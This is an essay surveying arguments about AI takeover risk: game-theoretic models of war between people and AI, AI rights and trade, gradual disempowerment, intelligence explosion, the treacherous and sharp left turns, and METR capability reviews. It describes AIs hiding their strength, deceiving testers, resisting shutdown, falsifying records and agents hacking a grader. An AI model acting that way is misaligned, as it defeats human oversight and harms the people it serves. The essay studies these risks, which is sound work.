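In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson argued that people worry too much about whether strangers share their values. Our ancestors could keep the peace only with people who looked, talked and acted like them, so they had good reason to fear everyone else. Since then, people have learned to live with foreigners through trade, contracts, law and treaties. Hanson thinks these methods work with anyone who speaks a language we can translate and knows what behaviour to expect. He would treat robots as we treat foreigners, cautiously, but expecting to gain from trade. Different values can even help, because if you want a house with a sea view, you are better off if your rich neighbours prefer mountains.

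Matthew Barnett argues similarly about AIs whose goals are nothing like ours. If a paperclip maximiser with roughly human abilities could own property, it could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. If it stole or used violence, someone might deactivate it, and then it would make no more paperclips. A more capable AI would earn higher wages, so Barnett expects it could get rich lawfully and would have little need for a coup. He also thinks war is usually less efficient than trade.

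High wages reduce the temptation to commit crimes but don't remove it. An AI with a good income might earn more by secretly sabotaging a competitor, and the law would deter it only if the AI expected to be caught.

### Why rational agents still fight

War is puzzling if a deal would be better for both sides. The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard explanation in 1995, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to AI. In Goldstein's version, two sides divide resources, and if they fight, the winner takes whatever the war hasn't destroyed.

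Suppose the pot holds 100 units, a war would destroy 20 of them, and the AI has a 30% chance of winning. The AI can then expect 0.3 × 80 = 24 units from a war, and people can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56. Both sides prefer any deal that gives the AI between 24 and 44 units. If p is the AI's chance of winning and d is the fraction that a war destroys, the AI's share must lie between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

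The difference between these limits is d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Fearon gave three reasons why rational agents might still fight. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate that strength. If the AI thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, it will demand at least 48 units, but if people still put its chance at 30%, they will offer at most 44, so no deal is possible.

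Second, the stakes may be indivisible, as when two peoples claim the same holy city. One side can often pay the other to give up its claim, but some disputes with an AI might be hard to settle this way, such as whether people may switch it off.

The third reason is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose there are 100 units to divide in each of three years. A war at any time would destroy a fifth of everything that remained and settle how the rest was divided. The AI has a 30% chance of winning a war in the first year and a 90% chance after that.

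| What happens | People get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | 168 on average | 72 on average |
| Peace, with a new bargain after the first year | At most 156 | At least 144 |
| A binding 60–40 split for all three years | 180 | 120 |

If people keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most all 100 units in the first year. By the second year it could expect to win 144 of the remaining 200 in a war, so people could get no more than 56 by bargaining. People therefore do better by attacking while they are still strong. Both sides would prefer the 60–40 split to a war, but the AI can't credibly promise it, because after the first year it would get only 80 units by keeping the promise and could expect 144 from a war. People and the AI may end up fighting even though neither has misjudged the other's strength.

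People might halt the development of more capable AI instead of going to war. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) proves that halting can leave both sides worse off than a promise they could trust. He recommends building mechanisms to enforce such promises while people can still halt development, because these mechanisms would have to bind an AI that might later outwit its enforcers.

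### War between AI and humanity

Goldstein thinks AI and humanity would be unusually prone to these problems. AI abilities are hard to measure, and nobody can estimate the chance of victory in a war from a multiple-choice test score. There would also be no earlier wars between AIs and humans to learn from. Goldstein accepts that the two sides won't necessarily disagree about a war just because it is hard to predict, but he expects AIs and people to analyse evidence differently and many people to be overconfident.

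Mohseni adds that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then under certain conditions every highly capable AI does better by appearing weak, whether or not its goals are good. Hiding its strength would then not be evidence that an AI has bad intentions, and tests of ability would fail to identify the highly capable AIs.

AI abilities may also grow in sudden jumps. Goldstein considers this more dangerous than steady growth because rational agents can often adjust a bargain gradually. Some bargains would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would become weaker, and people who let an AI improve itself would make it stronger, so neither side could easily offer half of what the other wanted.

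A war between people and AIs might be hard to limit. Enemies often stop at a river or a border, or spare each other's civilians, because each expects the other to do the same. AIs may have no civilians or cities, and some of their data centres are in human cities. AIs that had learned from human writing would know these conventions, but they would have less reason to keep them if people had nothing similar to spare in return. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, and letting them take part in democratic institutions.

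All of this applies to AIs with roughly human-level power. Goldstein sets aside far stronger AIs because they would lose almost nothing by fighting people.

### Rights for misaligned AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose a way to make peace more attractive. They consider misaligned AIs that might escape human control but could not defeat humanity without losses. People would want to switch off or retrain such an AI because it uses resources for a goal they don't share. The AI would want to disempower people to prevent this and to take their resources. Each side can attack the other or ignore it.

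| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people don't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

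Laws that threaten the AI with punishment don't help, because it already expects people to destroy it if they can. A right not to be switched off without good reason helps little, because it benefits the AI only by making people worse off, and the AI would doubt that people meant to respect it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce an ordinary contract, such as one in which an AI develops a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each side gains 3 units per trade, so 1,667 trades give it 5,001 units, more than it could get from a surprise attack. Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects to be attacked does better if it attacks too.

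The calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein claim that discounting would just increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade were worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 3,000 units, and a surprise attack would be worth more to it. These numbers are illustrative, but trade will restrain an AI only if the AI is patient and expects the trade to continue.

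An AI might also trade until it was rich enough to win easily, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein take this risk seriously, and suggest that AIs should lose their rights if they use their wealth to build weapons or improve themselves without human oversight. They think the risk is worth taking with moderately powerful AIs, because such AIs would otherwise attack at once. Their argument depends on the assumption that both sides start in a prisoner's dilemma. If an AI would have left people alone anyway, giving it the means to grow rich might make things worse.

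They also cite evidence that trade encourages peace among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, the two sides were human and continued to have things worth trading.

Researchers have begun to test whether AIs can use contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces CT-Bench, a bargaining task for self-interested agents built on language models. An AI might do well at such a task and still break a contract once no court could punish it.

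### When people have little to sell

AIs might want to trade with people long after becoming better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice should hire Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that superhuman AIs might employ people for the same reason.

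Whether an AI with different goals from ours would trade with people or come into conflict with them depends on what it is short of. Suppose its goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, every person uses energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

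Something like this happened to horses. Hanson notes that once cars replaced them, most horses could not earn enough to pay for their upkeep.

Mohseni's model shows when trade stops protecting people. Let θ be the fraction of its output that an AI could still produce without people, and let x be the share of the world's resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI doesn't care about people, trade can leave both sides better off only if

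1 − θ > x

If people need 10% of resources and the AI would lose only 5% of its output without their work, no such trade exists. Competition among AIs for human workers would raise wages, but never above what the work was worth to the AIs.

People may have another kind of leverage if they can harm the AI. If a conflict would cost it a fraction γ of its output, it may accept a deal that leaves people as well off as before when

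1 − θ + γ > x

In the example, people who could destroy another 8% of the AI's output might be safe, because 5% and 8% add up to more than 10%. But as the AI produced more, the same damage would be a smaller fraction of its output.

Economic growth could reduce the share of resources that people need. In Mohseni's calculations, if AI technology made resources 100 times as productive when people used them, people would need only 1% of those resources to live as well as before. Trade could then continue even if losing people would reduce the AI's output by only 5%. If losing them would not reduce its output at all, an AI that wanted as much as possible for itself would gain nothing by leaving them even 1%.

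Barnett replies, much as Bales does, that an AI that no longer needed people would also have less reason to harm them. Mohseni points out that such an AI could still harm people without attacking anyone, by paying more for land and energy than they could afford.

### Who enforces the law

People who owned enough might not need to work for AIs. Hanson points out that investments have long earned good returns, so modest savings could support many descendants if property rights remained secure. The danger is that AIs might stop respecting those rights once nobody could force them to.

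Barnett gives two reasons why AIs might continue to respect people's property. They would rely on the law to make long-term plans, and taking people's property would weaken it. They would also expect newer models to overtake them one day, so they might not want to set a precedent for taking property from agents that have become obsolete.

These reasons apply only if AIs see robbing people as a threat to their own property, and many legal systems have protected some owners and not others. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese inquisitors, who extorted money from wealthy Jewish merchants by threatening them with an inquisition. AIs could similarly keep strict rules among themselves and make an exception for humans, who would be easy to tell apart from AIs. If people lose all leverage, their legal protection will depend on what AIs value. Mohseni argues that laws could then protect people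 only if AIs enforced those laws out of concern for people, or if every AI had a built-in constraint against breaking them.

States have lived with rivals for centuries without any court that could reliably restrain them, and one critic argued from this that AIs with conflicting goals need not destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied in 2025 that states deter one another because each can do the others serious damage, and people might not be able to do the same to a vastly more powerful AI. They also doubted that the record of states over thousands of years is very reassuring.

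People could try to keep some power to deter AIs from attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would harm AIs far more than people. It would only need to be reliable enough to make an attack a bad gamble, but it would not deter an AI that could disable it first.

### Whether AIs would side with one another

The balance of power also depends on whether AIs would act together. Hanson advises people to live and work among robots and share institutions with them, so that many alliances include both humans and robots. A robot builder and a human builder might then have more in common with each other than with their customers.

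AIs may also distrust each other. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. They run on the same model, but neither can be sure that the other will cooperate. The paper also discusses the A-corp, a corporation run by AIs. The AI in charge would give broad powers only to AIs whose goals it trusted. It could still employ badly misaligned AIs by giving them narrow permissions and a small share of its resources to use as they liked. Ordinary companies manage staff in a similar way. But if AIs with different goals can cooperate, they could also cooperate against people.

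Cappelen and colleagues compare a world with one superintelligence to a world with many. Suppose each superintelligence has a 20% chance of being aligned. With only one, people have a 20% chance of surviving. With many, about a fifth would be aligned, and if all the AIs bargained peacefully, the aligned ones could secure about a fifth of the world's resources for people. Most people would prefer a certain fifth to a one-in-five chance of everything. However, the AIs might fight instead, or the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill everyone even while the aligned ones tried to stop them. Aligned AIs might also be less capable, and so secure less than a fifth.

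That share might also shrink over time. In another of Mohseni's results, AIs that keep more resources multiply faster. Suppose aligned AIs leave 10% of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 15% of what they have, the average penalty is 7.5%, which is less than aligned AIs give up, so misaligned AIs spread. If the monitors took 40%, the average penalty would be 20% and misaligned AIs would die out. But if the monitors were drawn from the AI population, even the higher penalty would fail once more than half the AIs were misaligned, because too few monitors would be aligned.

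### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control of the future even if no AI tried to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Workers earn about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%, so firms need people to make things and to buy them. Governments need the taxes people pay.

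If AI did the work more cheaply than people, money would no longer go mainly to workers. A firm that insisted on human staff or close human oversight would tend to lose business to firms that didn't. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the change.

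Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute disempowerment*. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy but may live comfortably on investments or government payments. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford food or energy. The two resemble what Bales calls disenfranchisement and incapacitation.

Neither outcome is inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this kind of scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption. Governments could also tax AI profits and distribute the money while voters can still insist on it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because they expect losses of economic, political and cultural influence to reinforce one another, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing those losses.

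Making every AI obey its owner would not solve this problem. A company's AI could do exactly what the company wanted and still put thousands of people out of work, and competition from a rival with an equally obedient AI would give the company a reason to continue. The conflict would then be between ordinary people and those who own the AIs. Mohseni finds that a small group controlling something AIs need, such as advanced chips, could remain well off until AIs were almost independent of humans. Everyone else would lose their leverage much earlier, and their living conditions would depend on how that group treated them.

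## What changes when an AI becomes much more capable

How long people keep any leverage over AIs depends on how capable AIs become. Greater capability can also make the same goal more dangerous. If a hospital gives an AI the goal of raising its recorded survival rate, a weak AI might recommend better staff rotas because it can't think of anything cleverer, while a stronger one might alter dead patients' records without leaving a trace.

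A more capable AI searches a wider range of options. Its bid for control would also be more likely to succeed, so a smaller difference in values is enough to make an attempt worthwhile. It depends less on people, since an AI that could direct robots and repair its own servers would lose little if nurses and engineers stopped cooperating. Its errors are also harder to correct, because an auditor who can check a staff rota may not understand a plan that no human could have devised. If the AI tries to keep its goal, greater capability also makes it better at stopping people from changing that goal.

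These effects don't have to appear at the same time. An AI that could break into almost any computer might still depend on people for electricity for decades. Greater capability can also make an AI safer, because the AI will misunderstand fewer instructions and, if it refuses harmful plans, will more often find a harmless plan that works.

### The feedback argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect very large gains in capability. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

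The argument needs a further premise. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the improvements could go on for ever and never add up to more than twice the first. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), therefore assumed that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Bostrom put the issue as a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

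rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement increases optimisation power. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

In a simple model of this, AIs do all the research on AI software, the stock of computers is fixed, and research effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Each time the total effort so far doubles, software quality doubles r times. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

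| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |

All three rows describe an AI that keeps improving itself, but only the last describes an explosion.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind such an explosion have too little support. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, it now takes about 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. Research also runs into physical limits, and into bottlenecks that greater intelligence can't remove. Finally, performance has often improved only steadily while computing power grew exponentially. Chess ratings, for example, rose at a roughly constant rate.

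The figures for chips are weaker evidence against accelerating progress than they seem. An 18-fold rise in effort is just over four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period. In the model, this would put r at roughly 5, so progress can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, if the research workforce grows quickly enough. The evidence from chess is also ambiguous. Every extra 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. Nobody has a natural unit of intelligence that would show whether to use ratings or odds.

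Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the argument. If AI makes a fraction f of research work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AIs do 100 times faster the work that takes up 80% of research time, research as a whole goes 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AIs could make it only 5 times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before. That 20% might be time spent waiting for computers to finish training experimental models.

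We now have some evidence about how soon this happens. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The growth of computing power had not sped up. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would already have prevented much acceleration. In the formula, a doubling is possible only if f is at least a half. But the shortage could still become severe later, and he thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he used to but "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expects fully automated research to make progress two or three times faster, which he thinks is more than people can handle.

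### Why speed matters

Suppose people need six months to notice a fault in an AI, agree on what is wrong, and repair it. If the AI's capability doubles every year, it will be about 1.4 times as capable when the repair is ready. If its capability doubles every month, it will be 64 times as capable, and the repair will have been designed for a version that has since been replaced. The AI could eventually reach the same level of capability in both cases.

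By the same arithmetic, a developer with a six-month lead has a system 1.4 times as capable as its competitor's in the slow case, and 64 times as capable in the fast one. Bostrom worried that such a gap could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough to dominate the world completely. This is close to what Tarsney calls absolute power. Bostrom thought that if the rise from human level to superintelligence took days, one project would probably finish before any other had begun. If it took decades, several projects would probably make the transition at the same time. If it took months or years, either could happen.

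This advantage leads to domination only if the leader turns better thinking into economic or military strength before rivals can copy, steal or stop its work, and then chooses to use that strength. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, but did not use that lead to dominate the world. Bostrom replied that human governments are held back by internal disagreement, moral scruples and uncertainty about whether they would win, and that an AI might have none of these. His reply depends on the AI's values and unity as well as its lead.

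Hanson doubted that a lead would grow so large. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations spread across many organisations, so no single project can outgrow the rest of the world. Firms do copy one another and hire one another's staff, but they also try to keep useful knowledge secret. METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative about Anthropic, because Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers. This suggests that faster research could itself become an advantage for one firm over others, though it doesn't show that Anthropic has a large lead.

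A lead can be dangerous even before it is decisive, because rivals who expect to fall behind may attack while they still can, for the reasons Fearon gave about shifting power.

### The treacherous turn

A misaligned AI has a reason to behave well while it is weak. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which the AI cooperates until it is strong enough to win, and then acts against people without warning. To do this, the AI must have something to gain from control and understand that people would correct or replace it if they knew what it wanted. It must also be able to hide its aims and judge when it has become strong enough.

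Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment when an AI is more capable. Suppose testers think an AI is equally likely to be aligned or only pretending to be. An aligned AI passes every test, while a pretender fails one test in ten on average. The pretender has about a 12% chance of passing twenty tests, so if the AI passes them all, the probability that it is aligned rises from 50% to 89%. If a more capable pretender would fail only one test in a thousand, the same twenty passes raise the probability only to 50.5%.

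The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2015 that an AI with bad values would probably give itself away first, in what he called a "sordid stumble". Deceiving people for years is difficult, and an AI would presumably do it badly at first. A recent incident gives him some support, because the AI agents involved acted while people could still stop them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

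Catching an AI's early, clumsy misbehaviour helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Training a model until the bad behaviour disappears may remove the motive, or it may teach the model to avoid detection. An AI might also gain ability so suddenly that it skips the stage when its misbehaviour is easy to catch. And an AI that concealed its aims would not appear in any list of incidents, so we can't use known incidents to estimate how many such AIs there are.

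Bostrom also described a version that involves no deception. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might start by doing useful work, because that is the best method it knows. Later it works out how to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its earlier helpfulness was a genuine attempt to achieve the same goal, and anyone inspecting its intentions at that stage might have found no plan to do anything else.

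### The sharp left turn

Soares described a related danger in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that an AI will at some point become good at many difficult fields at once, including some nobody trained it in, and that the methods that kept it aligned will then fail. He calls this the sharp left turn. It could happen even if the AI had not been pretending to be aligned, because its good behaviour might have depended on familiar situations without anyone, including the AI, knowing it.

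Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave them appetites for food and sex that served this end well enough at the time. When humans became clever enough to build rockets, they did not start to care about leaving as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception. Soares argues that the same general reasoning skill works in physics, engineering and psychology, so success in one field carries over to others. He sees nothing similar that would carry good goals over to new situations. Yudkowsky likewise thinks that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals.

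*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (2022), by Krakovna and three colleagues, separates the argument into three claims: an AI's abilities generalise to many fields, alignment methods that worked before stop working during this transition, and people can't intervene to prevent or correct the transition. Soares could be right about the first claim but wrong about the other two. For instance, if the AI's abilities grew over three years, developers might be able to keep testing it and adjusting its training during that time.

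Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, disputes the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution could adjust human genes only once a generation, so it was far too slow to respond when people began to pass on what they had learned during their lives and human abilities rose very quickly as a result. AI developers adjust the model throughout training, and they have already trained it on much of what people have written down. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect the same sudden jump in ability. In *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues for the reverse of Soares's claim, partly because judging whether a result is good is usually easier than producing it.

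Experiments show only that the kind of failure Soares describes is possible. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin could still run and jump in new levels, so its skill carried over but the intended goal did not. But the agent had never had to distinguish the coin from the end of the level during training. Developers who know about this confusion can add training examples that separate the two, but it is hard to do this for situations nobody has foreseen.

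In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025), who is Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, thinks that most current language models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as it grows as one of the limitations of its safety argument.

### Intelligence and power

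The most common objection to these arguments is that intelligence is not power. A superb chemist can't make a drug without a laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that people today have mostly the same brains as their ancient ancestors but control far more of their environment because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. On this view, we should ask what an AI can affect as well as how well it can think, and people can limit its power without limiting its intelligence.

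A lack of experiments would also slow an AI down. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI abilities won't stop at human level, because Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best within about a year. This is good evidence for their conclusion, but weaker evidence for how fast AIs would gain power, because a Go program can play itself millions of times and learn the result of each game immediately. A drug trial takes months however clever its designer is, and nobody can rerun an election to see which speech works best.

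Intelligence is one of the main ways of getting resources. People with good ideas raise money, hire laboratories and persuade others to help them, and criminals do the same by fraud. An AI might not have to seize anything at first, because companies would give it computers, money and staff in order to profit from its work. Accumulated knowledge might also favour AIs, because a company can copy a trained AI onto thousands of machines in a day, while a human apprentice needs years to learn a trade.

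The objection is therefore best read as being about delay and dependence. It makes it hard to believe that a newly built AI could take over in an afternoon, unless the AI could do enough through the internet alone. It is less reassuring about an AI that has spent five years running factories and drug trials, because people would already have willingly given that AI the resources and experimental results it needed.

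### What current measurements show

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined as the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's tasks mostly involve software. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

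The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error that large, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

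The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AIs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AIs than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even if the length of tasks AIs can complete doubles at a steady rate, the ability those tasks require may not be improving steadily.

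Real work seems to be harder for AIs than the tests used to measure them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AIs complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR found a similar weakness in judgement in its own tests. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

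These weaknesses matter for takeover, which would require good judgement in a situation with no precedent and no known right answers. Reliability matters too, because a plan with ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts if every step had to work the first time. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between what AIs can do and what they can do reliably protects people from a sudden takeover for now, but he doesn't expect the gap to last. The driverless taxi company Waymo spent more than a decade making its cars reliable, and by June 2026 they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

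METR measured the speed of research at Anthropic more directly. In an eleven-week study, its staff interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data and tracked progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. The index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

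There is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, which is the first turn of Good's loop. The evidence mostly concerns well-specified tasks, and a doubling of speed over one year can't show whether r is above or below 1. None of these measurements can show when an AI would become superintelligent. They also can't show what it would do, because a model with a 27-hour horizon could have any goal.

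### When safety depends on inability

Anthropic argued in its Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

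This is an unusually clear example of a system being judged safe more because of its limited capability than because of its values. The reviewers did not have to know the models' goals, because even models with bad goals would have struggled to cause a catastrophe. Their conclusion is compatible with the models being well aligned or with serious misalignment that nobody had found.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, because other evidence showed that the model couldn't do such research in the fields that mattered. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate several-week frontier research projects. But Mythos 5 had solved some tasks that no public model had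 solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR's 38 hard tasks were not enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities has to be made again for every new model, and it becomes harder to test as models improve. By November the margin of safety already looked small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

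## Whether real AI systems behave like optimisers

The AI in the classic argument has one goal, keeps it for years and judges every plan by it. An equally clever system whose goal kept changing could still cause terrible accidents, but it would be badly suited to a long and patient takeover. Some writers argue on theoretical grounds alone that very capable AIs will be consistent, while other researchers have studied how existing AIs behave.

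### The coherence argument

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens with the objection that expected utility's popularity with academics gives an AI no reason to use it. The usual answer is that an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility can give up things it values and get nothing in return.

Suppose an AI buys computing time for a company. It prefers supplier A to supplier B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay $1 to swap any contract for one it prefers. It starts with a contract from A. A trader offers to swap A's contract for C's, then C's for B's, then B's for A's. The AI accepts all three offers and ends up $3 poorer with the contract it started with, and the trader can then repeat the same offers.

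Philosophers call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines it as a case where the victim pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face.

The AI's circular preferences break a rule called transitivity. Three other rules matter here:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Independence: if the agent prefers one prospect to another, it still does when someone mixes both with the same chance of a third.
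- Continuity: the agent will give up a middling outcome for a gamble between a better and a worse one if the odds are good enough, and will refuse if they are bad enough.

Mathematicians have proved that an agent that obeys all four rules chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The argument about AI is that enough training should produce systems that obey the rules, because developers want competent systems and an agent that anyone can exploit for money isn't competent.

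One problem is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that breaks this rule might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. These choices may be odd, but they never lead to a guaranteed loss.

Completeness is also open to dispute. Suppose an AI prefers a good opera ticket to a bad one, but can't rank either against a football ticket. It might swap the good opera ticket for the football ticket, and then the football ticket for the bad opera ticket. But it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. This policy never requires it to act against its preferences, and its preferences remain incomplete.

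According to *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. One reader of the post found completeness quite reasonable, and challenged the author to describe a powerful and economically useful system that lacked it and didn't seem stupid.

Companies come close to meeting a similar challenge about transitivity. A board of three directors can prefer London to Paris, Paris to Rome and Rome to London, each by two votes to one, even if every director ranks the cities consistently. Boards still vote by majority, and rivals seldom make money from the resulting inconsistencies. People usually exploit one another by lying, making threats or knowing more, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Removing every inconsistency from an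 AI also takes effort, which its developers might do better to spend on teaching it about fraud.

A more basic difficulty is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The AI that lost $3 may have wanted C's contract at noon, B's at one o'clock and A's at two, in which case it got what it wanted. So we can't predict anything from the claim that an AI will maximise expected utility without specifying what its utility function is about. An AI would be dangerous if its utility function counted the paperclips that exist a century from now, but an AI whose utility function covered only the next five minutes could follow the four rules just as well.

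It seems reasonable to draw the weaker conclusion that training and competition will probably make AIs more consistent wherever inconsistency hurts their performance. How consistent they become and what goals they pursue depend on how people train them.

### Reward and goals

In reinforcement learning, developers give a system a numerical reward for doing well. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward need not become the system's goal. If developers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, each reward strengthens the computations in its network that led to the reward, such as those for recognising rubbish, moving towards it and putting it away. The robot may come to value collecting rubbish highly without valuing the reward signal.

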